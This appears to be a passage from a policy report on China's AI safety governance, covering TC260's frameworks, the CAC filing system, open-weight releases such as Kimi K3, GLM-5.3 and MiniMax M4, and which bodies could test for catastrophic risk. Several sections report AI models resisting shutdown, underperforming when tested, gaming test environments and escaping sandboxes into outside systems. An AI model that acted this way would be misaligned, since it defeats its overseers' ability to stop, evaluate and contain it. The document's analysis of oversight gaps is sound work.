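TC260 removed the sentence within three months. The draft national standard it released in May 2024 replaced the general provisions with an overview of the issues that AI services "currently face". The examples in CSET's translation are cybersecurity, data security and the protection of personal information. The final standard does not restore the sentence. Its bibliography, in CSET's translation, lists three other national standards, a guide to labelling AI content and the Interim Measures, but not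 Framework 1.0, in which TC260 had discussed weapons and loss of control seven months before the standard was issued.

The committee may have removed the passage because a national standard needs requirements that an assessor can check, and "pay close attention" is not one. It may also have decided to deal with the subject elsewhere, since Framework 1.0 appeared four months after the draft and covered it at much greater length. In either case, the subject moved from a standard that providers have to meet to a voluntary framework.

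### Three editions of the framework

TC260 has published an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during China's national cybersecurity week and under the CAC's guidance. Each edition lists AI risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures and governance proposals. The CAC calls Framework 2.0 a "technical document" of TC260 in its notice, which the newsletter Geopolitechs reproduces in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

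Press coverage can make the frameworks sound more authoritative than they are. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributed Framework 3.0 to "the Chinese government". According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 released it and drafted it with research institutes, companies and specialist bodies that included the CAC's data and technology centre. The centre's involvement suggests, though, that the CAC takes an interest in the contents.

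#### Weapons

The first edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), already described risks close to what Western evaluators call uplift. It said that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also said that AI could help people build cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically.

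TC260 recommended that developers keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training sets and get better at tracing what their systems are ultimately used for. It also recommended that they run regular safety tests, use simulated environments and write detailed reports, but it did not say which dangers to test for or ask developers to measure the weapons risk.

Framework 2.0 discussed in more detail how the knowledge might spread. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace quote its warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to these weapons. (Here "loss of control" refers to dangerous knowledge getting out, not an AI system.) They call the warning perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that, during training, modern AI models inevitably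 take in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses.

TC260 was particularly concerned that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Yet one of TC260's main countermeasures was to exclude sensitive data from training. That does little about retrieval, because a model can look up a paper outside its training data. A regulator would also have to control what the model can search, or test the finished system with its search tools switched on.

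In September 2024, TC260 recommended excluding weapons data from training data. This would be one of the easiest recommendations to add to the filing requirements, since providers already have to filter their training data. TC260 could have added it to the filing standard before April 2025, but the standard does not mention it.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives cyberattacks their own category. It says attackers can now launch complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and might build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. It also describes attacks that nobody ordered, in which an AI agent working on a legitimate task breaks the rules and attacks another system to complete the task. In serious cases, it says, this could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

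#### Loss of control

In 2024 TC260 classed loss of control as an ethical risk and treated it as a distant possibility. The committee wrote that AI might in future acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. Its countermeasures for ethical risks mostly addressed other problems. They included filtering training data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination, and equipping AI systems in government and other critical sectors with emergency controls.

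In Framework 2.0, TC260 still did not rule out that AI might one day become self-aware and try to break free of human control (China Daily, 2025). But the committee also proposed more practical measures. Sheehan and Singer note that in a new appendix on trustworthy AI, it put human control first among its principles and said that people should keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" to halt a system quickly.

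Chinese experts who commented on the second edition thought this was a real change. According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, counted the discussion of extreme risks among the most important updates. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the framework's core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang included humanity's long-term survival among the things the framework was meant to protect.

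Both names also appear among the main drafters of filing documents, Hong's on the 2024 document and Wang's on the 2025 standard. If these are the same people, which seems very likely, some of those who wrote the filing requirements knew a lot about catastrophic risks, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why the tests leave them out.

By 2026, TC260 described loss of control as something that had begun to happen. Framework 3.0 classes it partly as a risk inherent in models, alongside hallucination and injection attacks. According to the framework, a model trying to complete a task may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

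A box in the text gives examples that TC260 attributes to reports from the industry. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after users told them to shut down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Still others exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour poses new challenges for controlling and interrupting AI, and for the validity of safety evaluations.

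That last point applies to filing too. A capable model could easily recognise questions from a provider's test bank, and the filing standard has no check for this.

In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 also writes that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating its own progress, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve. The committee calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of development will go beyond what people can foresee and control. The 2024 filing document had mentioned AI that might modify itself, but only as one item in a list.

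The framework's statement of principles uses the term "catastrophic risk", calling for active study of common norms for dealing with such risks from AI. It also promises timely measures against risks to human survival and development, whereas the corresponding passage in 2024 covered only national security, the public interest and individual rights. This wording is significant because it comes from a body that the CAC guides. But the sentence on catastrophic risk calls only for study, and it also makes innovation the "first priority" of AI governance.

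#### Open-weight models

TC260's position has changed most on open-weight models. In 2024 the committee discussed open source mainly as a remedy for the risk that foreign export controls could cut off chips and software. It recommended releasing AI technology under open-source terms and building an open ecosystem. It noted that flaws in a foundation model could pass to models built on it, but it did not discuss people deliberately removing a model's safeguards.

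A year later, after Chinese developers had released many strong open-weight models, Framework 2.0 did discuss deliberate misuse. Sheehan and Singer describe it as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, including that they make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". As a countermeasure, the framework proposed only stronger assessment of how flaws spread between models, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

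Framework 3.0 identifies the central difficulty with open models, which is that users can remove, weaken or bypass their safeguards and developers cannot update or repair every copy. TC260 also criticizes closed models, because their developers set the safety rules alone and outsiders struggle to audit how they work. The passage does not propose withholding model weights.

### Registering the most powerful systems

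Framework 1.0 comes closer than any other official text to a filing duty for frontier models. TC260 proposed that authorities register AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and systems used in particular industries. It also proposed that authorities require both kinds of system to have safety protections at every stage, from design and research to use and maintenance.

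Entry in this register would depend on what a system can do, whereas filing depends on a service's audience. A model that designs proteins for a few hundred laboratories has almost no influence on public opinion, but it might well exceed a capability threshold. The protections would also start during research, which the Interim Measures do not cover if the public cannot use the result.

TC260 did not give a figure for the threshold, name an agency to keep the register or set a penalty for failing to register. The two measures are also ambiguous. "Computing capacity" could mean the computing power used to train a model or the amount available to run it. A limit on training computation would be easy to apply, because a developer knows how much it used before anyone tests the model, but an efficient developer could build a dangerous model while staying below the limit. A threshold for reasoning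 would reflect the danger more closely, but somebody would have to choose the tests and keep them up to date.

Registration would not necessarily involve an evaluation, since the same paragraph of Framework 1.0 calls separately for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels. If the two proposals are meant to work together, they could amount to something like a licence for frontier models, in which registration identifies the models and risk-based tests determine the requirements they must meet. They could also be separate measures that result in a list of powerful systems and an unrelated set of tests for applications.

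Framework 1.0 introduced only the idea of grading AI systems, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Framework 2.0 added a method for grading risks by application, level of intelligence and scale of use, with five levels from "low" to "extremely serious". Sheehan and Singer describe this method and a call for an "AI safety assessment system", but their account of Framework 2.0 does not mention registration. Framework 3.0 keeps the three factors, says that the grade should determine the countermeasures, and includes an appendix on the principles of grading.

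A grade of this kind differs from a capability threshold because two of its three factors concern where and how widely people use a system. An ordinary chatbot with 300 million users in hospitals and banks could receive a higher grade than a far more capable model with a handful of users. The scheme could identify frontier models if a very high level of intelligence were enough by itself for the top grade, but it could miss some of the most dangerous ones if regulators averaged the factors.

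Sheehan and Singer report that ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard based on the grading scheme. The title SESEC gives for the planned standard refers to grading AI "applications", which suggests that it will mainly cover uses of AI rather than the underlying models. TC260 expected sector regulators to adapt the scheme to their own fields.

### Law, guidance and political signals

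China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The amendments added a clause on AI, which has the highest legal force of any text discussed here. Under the clause, the state supports AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. The clause gives companies no new duties and does not mention catastrophic risk or filing. The CAC could cite it to support broader tests, since "risk assessment" is wide enough to include biology, but could equally cite it for the content tests it already runs.

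TC260's guideline on emergency response for generative AI services applies after something has gone wrong. Framework 1.0 had called for emergency plans, drills and a system for sharing information about threats. Such preparations could limit the damage from a runaway agent or an AI-assisted cyberattack. But they give officials no reason to keep a model off the market, and they are of little use once someone has copied instructions for making a pathogen.

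The political signals became stronger in 2026. Xi Jinping addressed the risk of losing control of AI in a July speech, and in September the CAC warned about loss of control and dangers in biology. The CAC's warning is especially relevant because the CAC also decides which models to accept. But the warning was addressed to the public, and provincial offices would need instructions on what to test, how to score it and what to do with a model that fails.

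Chinese leaders' concern about catastrophic risk does not necessarily mean they support blocking the launch of dangerous models. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a powerful but governable technology, while the American debate focuses on whether it could threaten humanity. An official with that view might well prefer monitoring and emergency controls to refusing a launch.

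| Text | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, AI clause (2026) | Statute | General risk assessment and supervision by the state |
| Filing standard (2025) | Recommended, but the benchmark for filing in practice | Content tests, with none for catastrophic risk |
| TC260-003 (2024) | Committee document used for filing, since replaced | Attention to weapons, malware, deception and self-replication, without a test |
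| Frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 (2024–2026) | Non-binding | Countermeasures, grading and study of common norms |
| Emergency-response guideline | Non-binding | Preparation for incidents |
| Xi's speech and the CAC's warning (2026) | Political signals | Attention to loss of control and, from the CAC, biology |

Scholars outside government have also drafted comprehensive AI laws with provisions on the most powerful models, but these drafts have no official force.

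### Early drafts of rules, or declarations

Sheehan and Singer argue that Framework 2.0 could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Their best evidence is that within four months of the first edition, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. They compare the framework to the voluntary AI risk guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and rules much faster.

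Sheehan and Singer also concluded that TC260 wrote the framework mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, rather than for foreigners. The framework came with an official English translation and refers to China's diplomatic initiative on AI governance, which could suggest a diplomatic purpose. But TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a meeting of the United Nations General Assembly at which China presented a different AI initiative. A mainly domestic audience makes it more likely that the passages on weapons and loss of control reflect real concerns.

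The frameworks impose no duties, which supports a more sceptical reading. Geopolitechs called Framework 1.0 a "declaration" of goals and principles, and observed that the CAC had not hurried to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI. In its view, annual updates to the framework let the agency keep its influence without legislating. But it also saw the first framework as groundwork for detailed rules, and compared the second to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life. Developers are still free to decide whether to follow those measures.

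The history of the filing standard offers a partial test of the two readings. TC260 released the draft in May 2024, published Framework 1.0 in September and had the final standard ready by the following April. A comparison of the draft and final standard in translation shows that the committee added technical duties in that period, including backdoor inspections and a section on on-device models. It could also have added something on weapons or loss of control, which it had just written about in Framework 1.0, but it did not.

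The labelling standards are weaker evidence for Sheehan and Singer's argument than they first appear. Labels help the authorities trace who made a piece of content and limit false information, both CAC priorities long before it took an interest in bioweapons. Their quick adoption shows that TC260 can turn a framework into standards within about a year, but the committee may not do so for risks outside the CAC's traditional concerns. Sheehan and Singer themselves write that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk.

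But the evidence from the filing standard is also getting old. TC260 finished the standard before Framework 3.0, Xi's speech, the CAC's warning and the incidents in which models broke out of test environments. The committee has since set up a working group on AI safety. Drafters who began a revision today would have a very different set of official statements to work from, and could quote several of them in proposing a test for biological misuse.

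For now, a provincial office that asked a developer for such a test would have political support but no provision to cite. A new edition of the filing standard could add one, although the last edition took almost 18 months to go from public draft to entry into force. On the same schedule, a draft released in early 2027 would take effect in the second half of 2028. The CAC could act sooner by telling local offices to add questions to their own rounds of testing.

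## Which models the filing rule reaches

Companies have to file the models they use to offer services to the public in China. If the CAC added a test for biological misuse, it would apply only to those models. Catastrophic risk, however, depends on what a model can do, wherever it runs and whoever uses it. The filing rule often covers China's strongest models, since the companies that train them also run popular chatbots. But a developer does not have to file a model that it only publishes for download or keeps to itself, however capable the model is.

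### The scope and the exemption

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public in the [mainland] PRC" (English text from AGORA). Article 22 counts a company as a provider even if it offers only a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model. Article 17 limits the filing duty to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

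Article 2 also exempts companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies from the Measures if they develop and use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, lists this among the notable changes in the final text and calls it a pro-innovation carve-out for research and internal applications. The exemption applies regardless of how much computing power a developer used, what the model can do or how many employees work with it.

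The filing standard has the same limit, because it defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, 2025, full Chinese text). Adding a new test to the standard would therefore not, by itself, extend it to more models.

Within that boundary, officials interpret the duty broadly. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a guide for companies that need to file, by 崔, 范 and other Chinese practitioners, warns that any service offering the public information or interaction may count as able to influence opinion. It reports that the first products from foreign companies to complete filing included Mercedes-Benz's virtual assistant and Tesla's customer-service bot. A laboratory can still run a frontier model internally for a year without filing anything,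 even though carmakers file assistants that hardly anyone would consider dangerous.

### Five hard examples

The table applies the rule to five situations. It splits one of them, a model sold only to businesses or only abroad, because the answer differs between the two cases.

| Example | Does filing apply? | Is that clear from the text? | When does the risk arise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot in China | Yes | Mostly | For misuse, at launch |
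| Weights uploaded to a foreign site | Probably not to the upload, but yes to a public service in China built on the weights | No | At the upload, and permanently |
| Model used only inside its developer | No | Yes | During training and testing |
| Model sold only to Chinese businesses | Depends on how officials read "public" | No | When the first customer gets access |
| Model offered only abroad | No | Yes | When the first customer gets access |
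| Major upgrade of a filed model | Yes, though the provider repeats the assessment itself | Partly | During training, then when the upgrade goes live |

#### A public chatbot

Filing best suits the risk that members of the public will misuse a chatbot. They cannot do so before it launches, so a test just before launch comes at the right time. Officials can also examine the model fairly well. The Guangzhou municipal government's local filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, calls for test accounts both with and without the provider's added content controls. Launch matters less for loss of control, because a model can misbehave during training.

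Companies still misjudge whether they have to file. 崔 and colleagues point out that the rules contain no exemption for testing, so they cover a beta test open to unspecified members of the public, which some companies assume is not a public service. An app that calls a filed model only has to register, but if the company fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own data), it has to file it as a new service. Some companies overlook this second requirement.

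Officials do pursue unfiled products. In 2025, officials in Jiangsu province found 50 websites and 42 apps offering generative AI without having filed or registered, and gave them a deadline to do so. Shanghai's internet office opened cases against three websites that had restored AI features that officials had made them remove. Inspectors can find products like these by opening a browser or an app store, but they can't find a model on a company's internal servers that way.

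#### Weights uploaded to a foreign site

Neither the Measures nor the filing standard mentions the publication of model weights. The more natural reading is that weights are not yet a service, because they generate nothing until somebody runs them. Anyone who runs them for the Chinese public becomes a provider and has to file, but people who run them privately or serve only users in other countries do not. A regulator who wanted to cover publication could instead cite Article 22, which refers to programming interfaces "and other means", and argue that people in China can obtain the weights.

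The closest provision in the standard covers models that run on a user's own device. The provider must install a content-review module, have users activate the service through an official channel, and send security updates when the device is online, according to the text from the State Administration for Market Regulation. This could work for a phone maker that ships a finished product, but someone who downloads raw weights can leave the module out.

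Timing is the bigger problem. A regulator who discovers a dangerous chatbot a week after launch can stop most of the danger by ordering the company to suspend it, but a week after dangerous weights are uploaded, thousands of people may already have copies. A check on open weights therefore has to come before the upload, and nothing in the Measures ties the upload to the date of filing.

#### A model used only inside its developer

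The text is clear that filing does not apply here. This matters because recent evidence suggests that a model can do harm before release. The Shanghai company MiniMax tested its M4 model before releasing it in December 2026. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that M4 showed that it could chain software flaws together to break out of its test environment, gain higher privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its internal defences in response.

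MiniMax reported these abilities from benchmark tests and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Reinforcement learning is hard to monitor closely. MiniMax describes training infrastructure for M4 that handles on the order of a million sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents practise. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts how, in the United States, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Those agents were not part of a public launch.

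Filing would come too late for such incidents. 崔 and colleagues advise companies to allow about a month for preparing data, two months for training and two more for adjustments before they submit a model. The standard requires a provider to separate the systems that train the model from those that run it for users. The stated purpose of this requirement is to prevent data leaks and improper access, and assessors do not check whether the model itself could escape.

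#### A model sold only to businesses or only abroad

Suppose a developer sells access only to Chinese companies. A bank that uses the model for its own analysts is exempt because it doesn't offer the model to the public. The developer's position is less clear, because it provides a service through an API, which Article 22 covers, but its customers may not be "the public". Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) notes that the Measures do not define use by the public, and predicts that officials will decide case by case. If they interpret the term broadly, the limits of the exemption will become less clear.

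In many of these cases, a developer that wants Chinese business customers has a commercial reason to file even where the law may not require it. A customer building a public app can use the lighter registration procedure only if the underlying model is filed. The Guangzhou municipal government requires no security assessment report for that procedure.

Article 2 does not cover a service offered only to people outside mainland China. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other authorities block a foreign service that breaks Chinese rules, but the Measures contain no equivalent for a Chinese service abroad. An attacker in another country could still use such a service against Chinese networks. Developers can also reach foreign users without much publicity. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that a model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter, a platform that gives users access to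 many companies' models, before Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash.

#### A major upgrade of a filed model

Article 17 requires providers to make an original filing and to report modifications. The standard does not say what makes an update "important" enough to require a new security assessment. The provider carries out this assessment itself, and the standard's assessment method only requires an assessor to check that records of it exist. 崔 and colleagues class a major change without a modification filing as a form of "false filing", with at least the same liability as never having filed.

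A provider may in good faith overlook an upgrade that matters for catastrophic risk. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, without changing the architecture. In the company's own tests, the score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model builds attacks from software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. A provider that judged updates by changes in architecture or in answers to political questions could have treated this one as minor. Adding tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, might not count as a model update.

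Under the practitioners' advice, a small company that fine-tunes someone else's filed model has to file the result as a new service, but a large developer that fine-tunes its own filed model may be able to handle it as a modification. This is so even though the large developer is far more likely to produce a frontier model.

### Three releases in 2026

In 2026, Chinese developers released several models close enough to the frontier that the timing of a check mattered. Three of these releases show who made the decisions.

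#### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July and promised to publish the weights later that month. The model's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), showed a countdown to 27 July. The company published the weights that day, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

In *China's Mythos Moment*, a writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk said that K3 had come out "seemingly without close scrutiny", as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had in June, and that the authorities did not seem to check releases for cyber or biological capabilities. This is an outside impression from before the weights were public, and officials could have questioned Moonshot privately in the days between the launch and the upload. Still, Moonshot announced the upload date itself and kept to it, so the decision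 looks like the company's rather than the government's.

Foreign governments ran the government tests of K3 that became public. In July, the American and British AI institutes jointly evaluated the model on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. K3 never achieved the most severe result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable proprietary models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. A regulator therefore probably didn't need to stop K3 because of cyberattack risk, but ExploitBench doesn't measure biological risk.

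#### GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August and announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. In the meantime, selected security partners could work with the model in controlled environments. Axios attributes the decision to the company and mentions no Chinese regulator. Z.ai's stated reason, that the model had turned out to be very capable at finding and exploiting flaws, also fits a company decision.

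Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. The model's score at building working attacks also more than doubled, which the company had not intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Nobody outside Z.ai could easily have known about the increase before launch, and a regulator relying on the company's plans for the model would have missed it.

Z.ai delayed only the release of the weights. It was already selling access to GLM-5.3 through its API and through subscriptions that started at $18 a month. Filing would have required checks on the paid service but not on the download. For catastrophic risk, it makes more sense to check the weights before release, as Z.ai did, because a company can monitor or cut off customers of its service, while Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public. But two weeks is a short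 time to fix any problems the tests find.

#### MiniMax M4

In December, MiniMax went further and withheld some of M4's capabilities from the public version, saying it would provide them separately to a limited number of compliant research institutions in China. M4 has about 2.7 trillion parameters, and MiniMax places it at the frontier of both Chinese and open-source models. Besides attacking computer systems, the model had broken modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes with no publicly reported breaks and found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code.

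Ma presents the restriction as MiniMax's own decision, and quotes Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who calls the recent tightening by Chinese developers "self-initiated". DeepSeek had published a risk policy the week before. The evidence is weaker here than for GLM-5.3, because a state newspaper has a reason to credit Chinese companies with acting responsibly. Companies may also have acted to avoid an order, since Reuters had reported in July that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models.

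In all three cases, the company made the publicly known decision, and no published account describes the CAC delaying a release or setting a condition. The CAC could have applied pressure privately without leaving a public trace, but the lack of any such account suggests that the precautions depended on each developer. Developers became more cautious between July and December without any known change to the filing rules.

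### Export controls as a second gate

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed a different kind of check, export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through websites, apps or APIs. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

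Export control could fill two gaps in filing. It applies when technology leaves the country, so it could cover a model with no Chinese users. It could also apply before a developer uploads open weights to a foreign site, and a check on open weights has to happen before the upload.

Much depends on how the ministry treats open-source releases. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Together, these provisions suggest that a developer might need a licence to publish a restricted model for the first time, after which anyone could share it freely. That would be sensible, because controlling a file that anyone can already download achieves little.

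But the exemption could also make the rule ineffective. If a developer can publish weights on a Chinese site without a licence, the technology is then "already public", and posting a copy on a foreign site the next day would need no permission. The ministry could close this gap by treating the first open publication as an export wherever the server is. A simplified licence could also be a formality, particularly if the officials who grant it have no test results.

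The draft would leave other gaps. A foreign attacker could still use a restricted model through its API, and a model could still cause damage from inside its developer's laboratory. Export control also has a different purpose from overseeing catastrophic risks. A ministry that controls exports may care mainly about keeping an advantage over other countries, and could block a harmless model for its commercial value while letting a dangerous one circulate at home.

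Under the proposal, companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list comes into force, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). MiniMax released M4 during this period, but Ma's account of the release does not mention a registration. For now the ministry can learn about some exports, but it is too early to say whether it will use registration to stop any.

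### Is a gate on services useless for open weights?

The filing rule applies to services, and published model weights are not a service. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them. A developer could comply with every rule for its Chinese chatbot and still release the same model worldwide without the chatbot's filters.

The usual reply is that Chinese developers want a domestic market and seldom surprise their regulators. A company that earns money from Chinese users is unlikely to upload a model against the CAC's wishes, whatever Article 2 says about uploads, because the CAC can delay its next product. Filing also brings subsidies, and 崔 and colleagues list dozens of local ones. For example, Shijingshan district in Beijing covers up to 30 percent of computing costs for developers of filed models, to a maximum of 10 million yuan, and Xuhui district in Shanghai offers a company up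 to 5 million yuan for completing filings or registrations.

The claim about surprises also has some support. ChinaTalk reports that developers are in regular informal contact with regulators, and expects that a developer with an unusually dangerous model would seek informal approval before releasing it, for fear of a crackdown. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion from the week after K3's launch, Irene Zhang said that on paper the registry involves no testing for biological risk, but that in practice the CAC is probably in close contact with the companies. She doubted that officials had no idea what a model could do before it came out.

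Her colleagues were less confident. Aqib Zakaria saw no government system for noticing that a particular model was different, so officials would have to rely on the developer to tell them. Lily Ottinger, who had visited Chinese AI companies, had the impression that researchers there would make their models "exactly as safe as is required by law" and think no further about safety, partly because they are short of computing power. If she is right, a developer may have little to report because it has not run the tests. Z.ai and MiniMax have since done more than the law required, so her description does not fit every company.

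The reply is convincing about the CAC's power to stop an upload, but much less so about whether officials would know beforehand which upload to stop. The CAC could probably stop Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax from publishing weights with a phone call, and a formal rule on uploads would add little to that. It has less influence over a university group or a start-up that sells only abroad, though few of those can afford to train a frontier model. But officials can learn through informal contact only what the developer has discovered, and Z.ai had not planned for GLM-5.3 to become so good at building attacks.

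## Who could carry out the tests

A regulator needs biologists to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It also needs engineers to test whether the model could escape, by building realistic networks and watching what the model does in them. Several Chinese organisations have some of this expertise but cannot stop a launch. Nothing public suggests that the CAC, which can stop one, has the expertise.

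| Body | Published tests relevant to catastrophic risk | Power over a launch |
|---|---|---|
| CAC and provincial offices | None | Can withhold acceptance |
| CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank | Tests of coding models, jailbreaks and on-device agents | None |
| The industry ministry's information security centre | None, as its benchmark was still at the planning stage in July 2026 | None known |
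| TC260's AI safety working group | None, as it writes standards | Indirect, through the filing standard |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Frontier risk assessment of about 20 models | None |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | None of its own | None |
| Concordia AI | Regular monitoring and a commissioned assessment of a DeepSeek model | None |

### The agency with the power

Filing is the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI services in China, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies that matter for US–China talks on AI safety. The CAC, which runs the filing system, is closely tied to information control. Its head since 2018, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the CAC, so the Asia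 Society expects the agency's assessments of AI threats to reach the top leadership quickly.

That would help if a tester found something alarming. But no published account describes the CAC or a provincial office testing a model for weapons uplift or loss of control, and their staff's work under the filing standard has only given them practice in judging content.

The CAC could have outside bodies run the tests instead of hiring its own virologists. Some of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 said the CAC had already handed filing tests to outside agencies. It also works with technical bodies such as CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team. Oversight would therefore depend largely on whether any outside body is able to test for catastrophic risks.

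### The industry ministry's two benchmarks

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is the most obvious state body to run the tests. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part.

CAICT released version 2.0 on 10 February 2026. According to AI Safety in China, the original version covered content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. The new version adds agents, the use of AI in sectors such as energy and finance, and "frontier safety", which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. CAICT's stated list now includes most of what the filing standard leaves out.

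The tests CAICT has run and published are much narrower. The 2024 benchmark did have items on a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding recalls in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. But CAICT's update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucinations, and Ding concluded that the scope was shrinking.

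Ding partly corrected this in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, after finding tests of coding models that he had missed. In July 2025 CAICT had graded 15 such models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". CAICT also found that the rate at which a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content rose by 200 percent under attack.

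In another test, CAICT and the technology company Ant Group examined the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 and found content from sensitive categories in 6 percent of cases. They called this a new type of content security risk. Loss-of-control tests also examine a model's reasoning, so CAICT has practised this technique, although here it was looking for forbidden content.

CAICT's first results for 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. These seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT invited companies to register for its next round of tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The planned topics included the security of coding models and AI smartphones, and how much coding an AI system can do autonomously. AI Safety in China pointed out that the categories announced for the first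 half of the year covered only part of version 2.0, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the frontier risks systematically.

CAICT has no say over launches, and a company that expects a bad grade can choose not to register. Voluntary registration would be a problem for filing, because the models that most need testing might never enter. CAICT also anonymises most of its results, so the public can learn how many models did badly but usually not which ones. This would not matter much for filing, because CAICT could give the CAC the names privately.

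In July 2026 a second body under the same ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts to build another benchmark. Only five months after CAICT released version 2.0, the centre said that current frameworks did not meet complex governance needs. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the new benchmark would cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.

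The centre also plans to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the filing standard. It may have borrowed the standard's list, although Chen does not name the individual risks. If so, the benchmark would make the existing content tests more rigorous by adding stress tests and automated "fuzzing" (feeding a model large numbers of varied inputs), but it would not add tests for weapons or escape.

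### TC260's working group

TC260 writes the standard that officials use to judge models, but it does not test models itself. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety, WG9. Until then, it had handled AI safety mainly through a group that also dealt with other new technologies, such as quantum computing.

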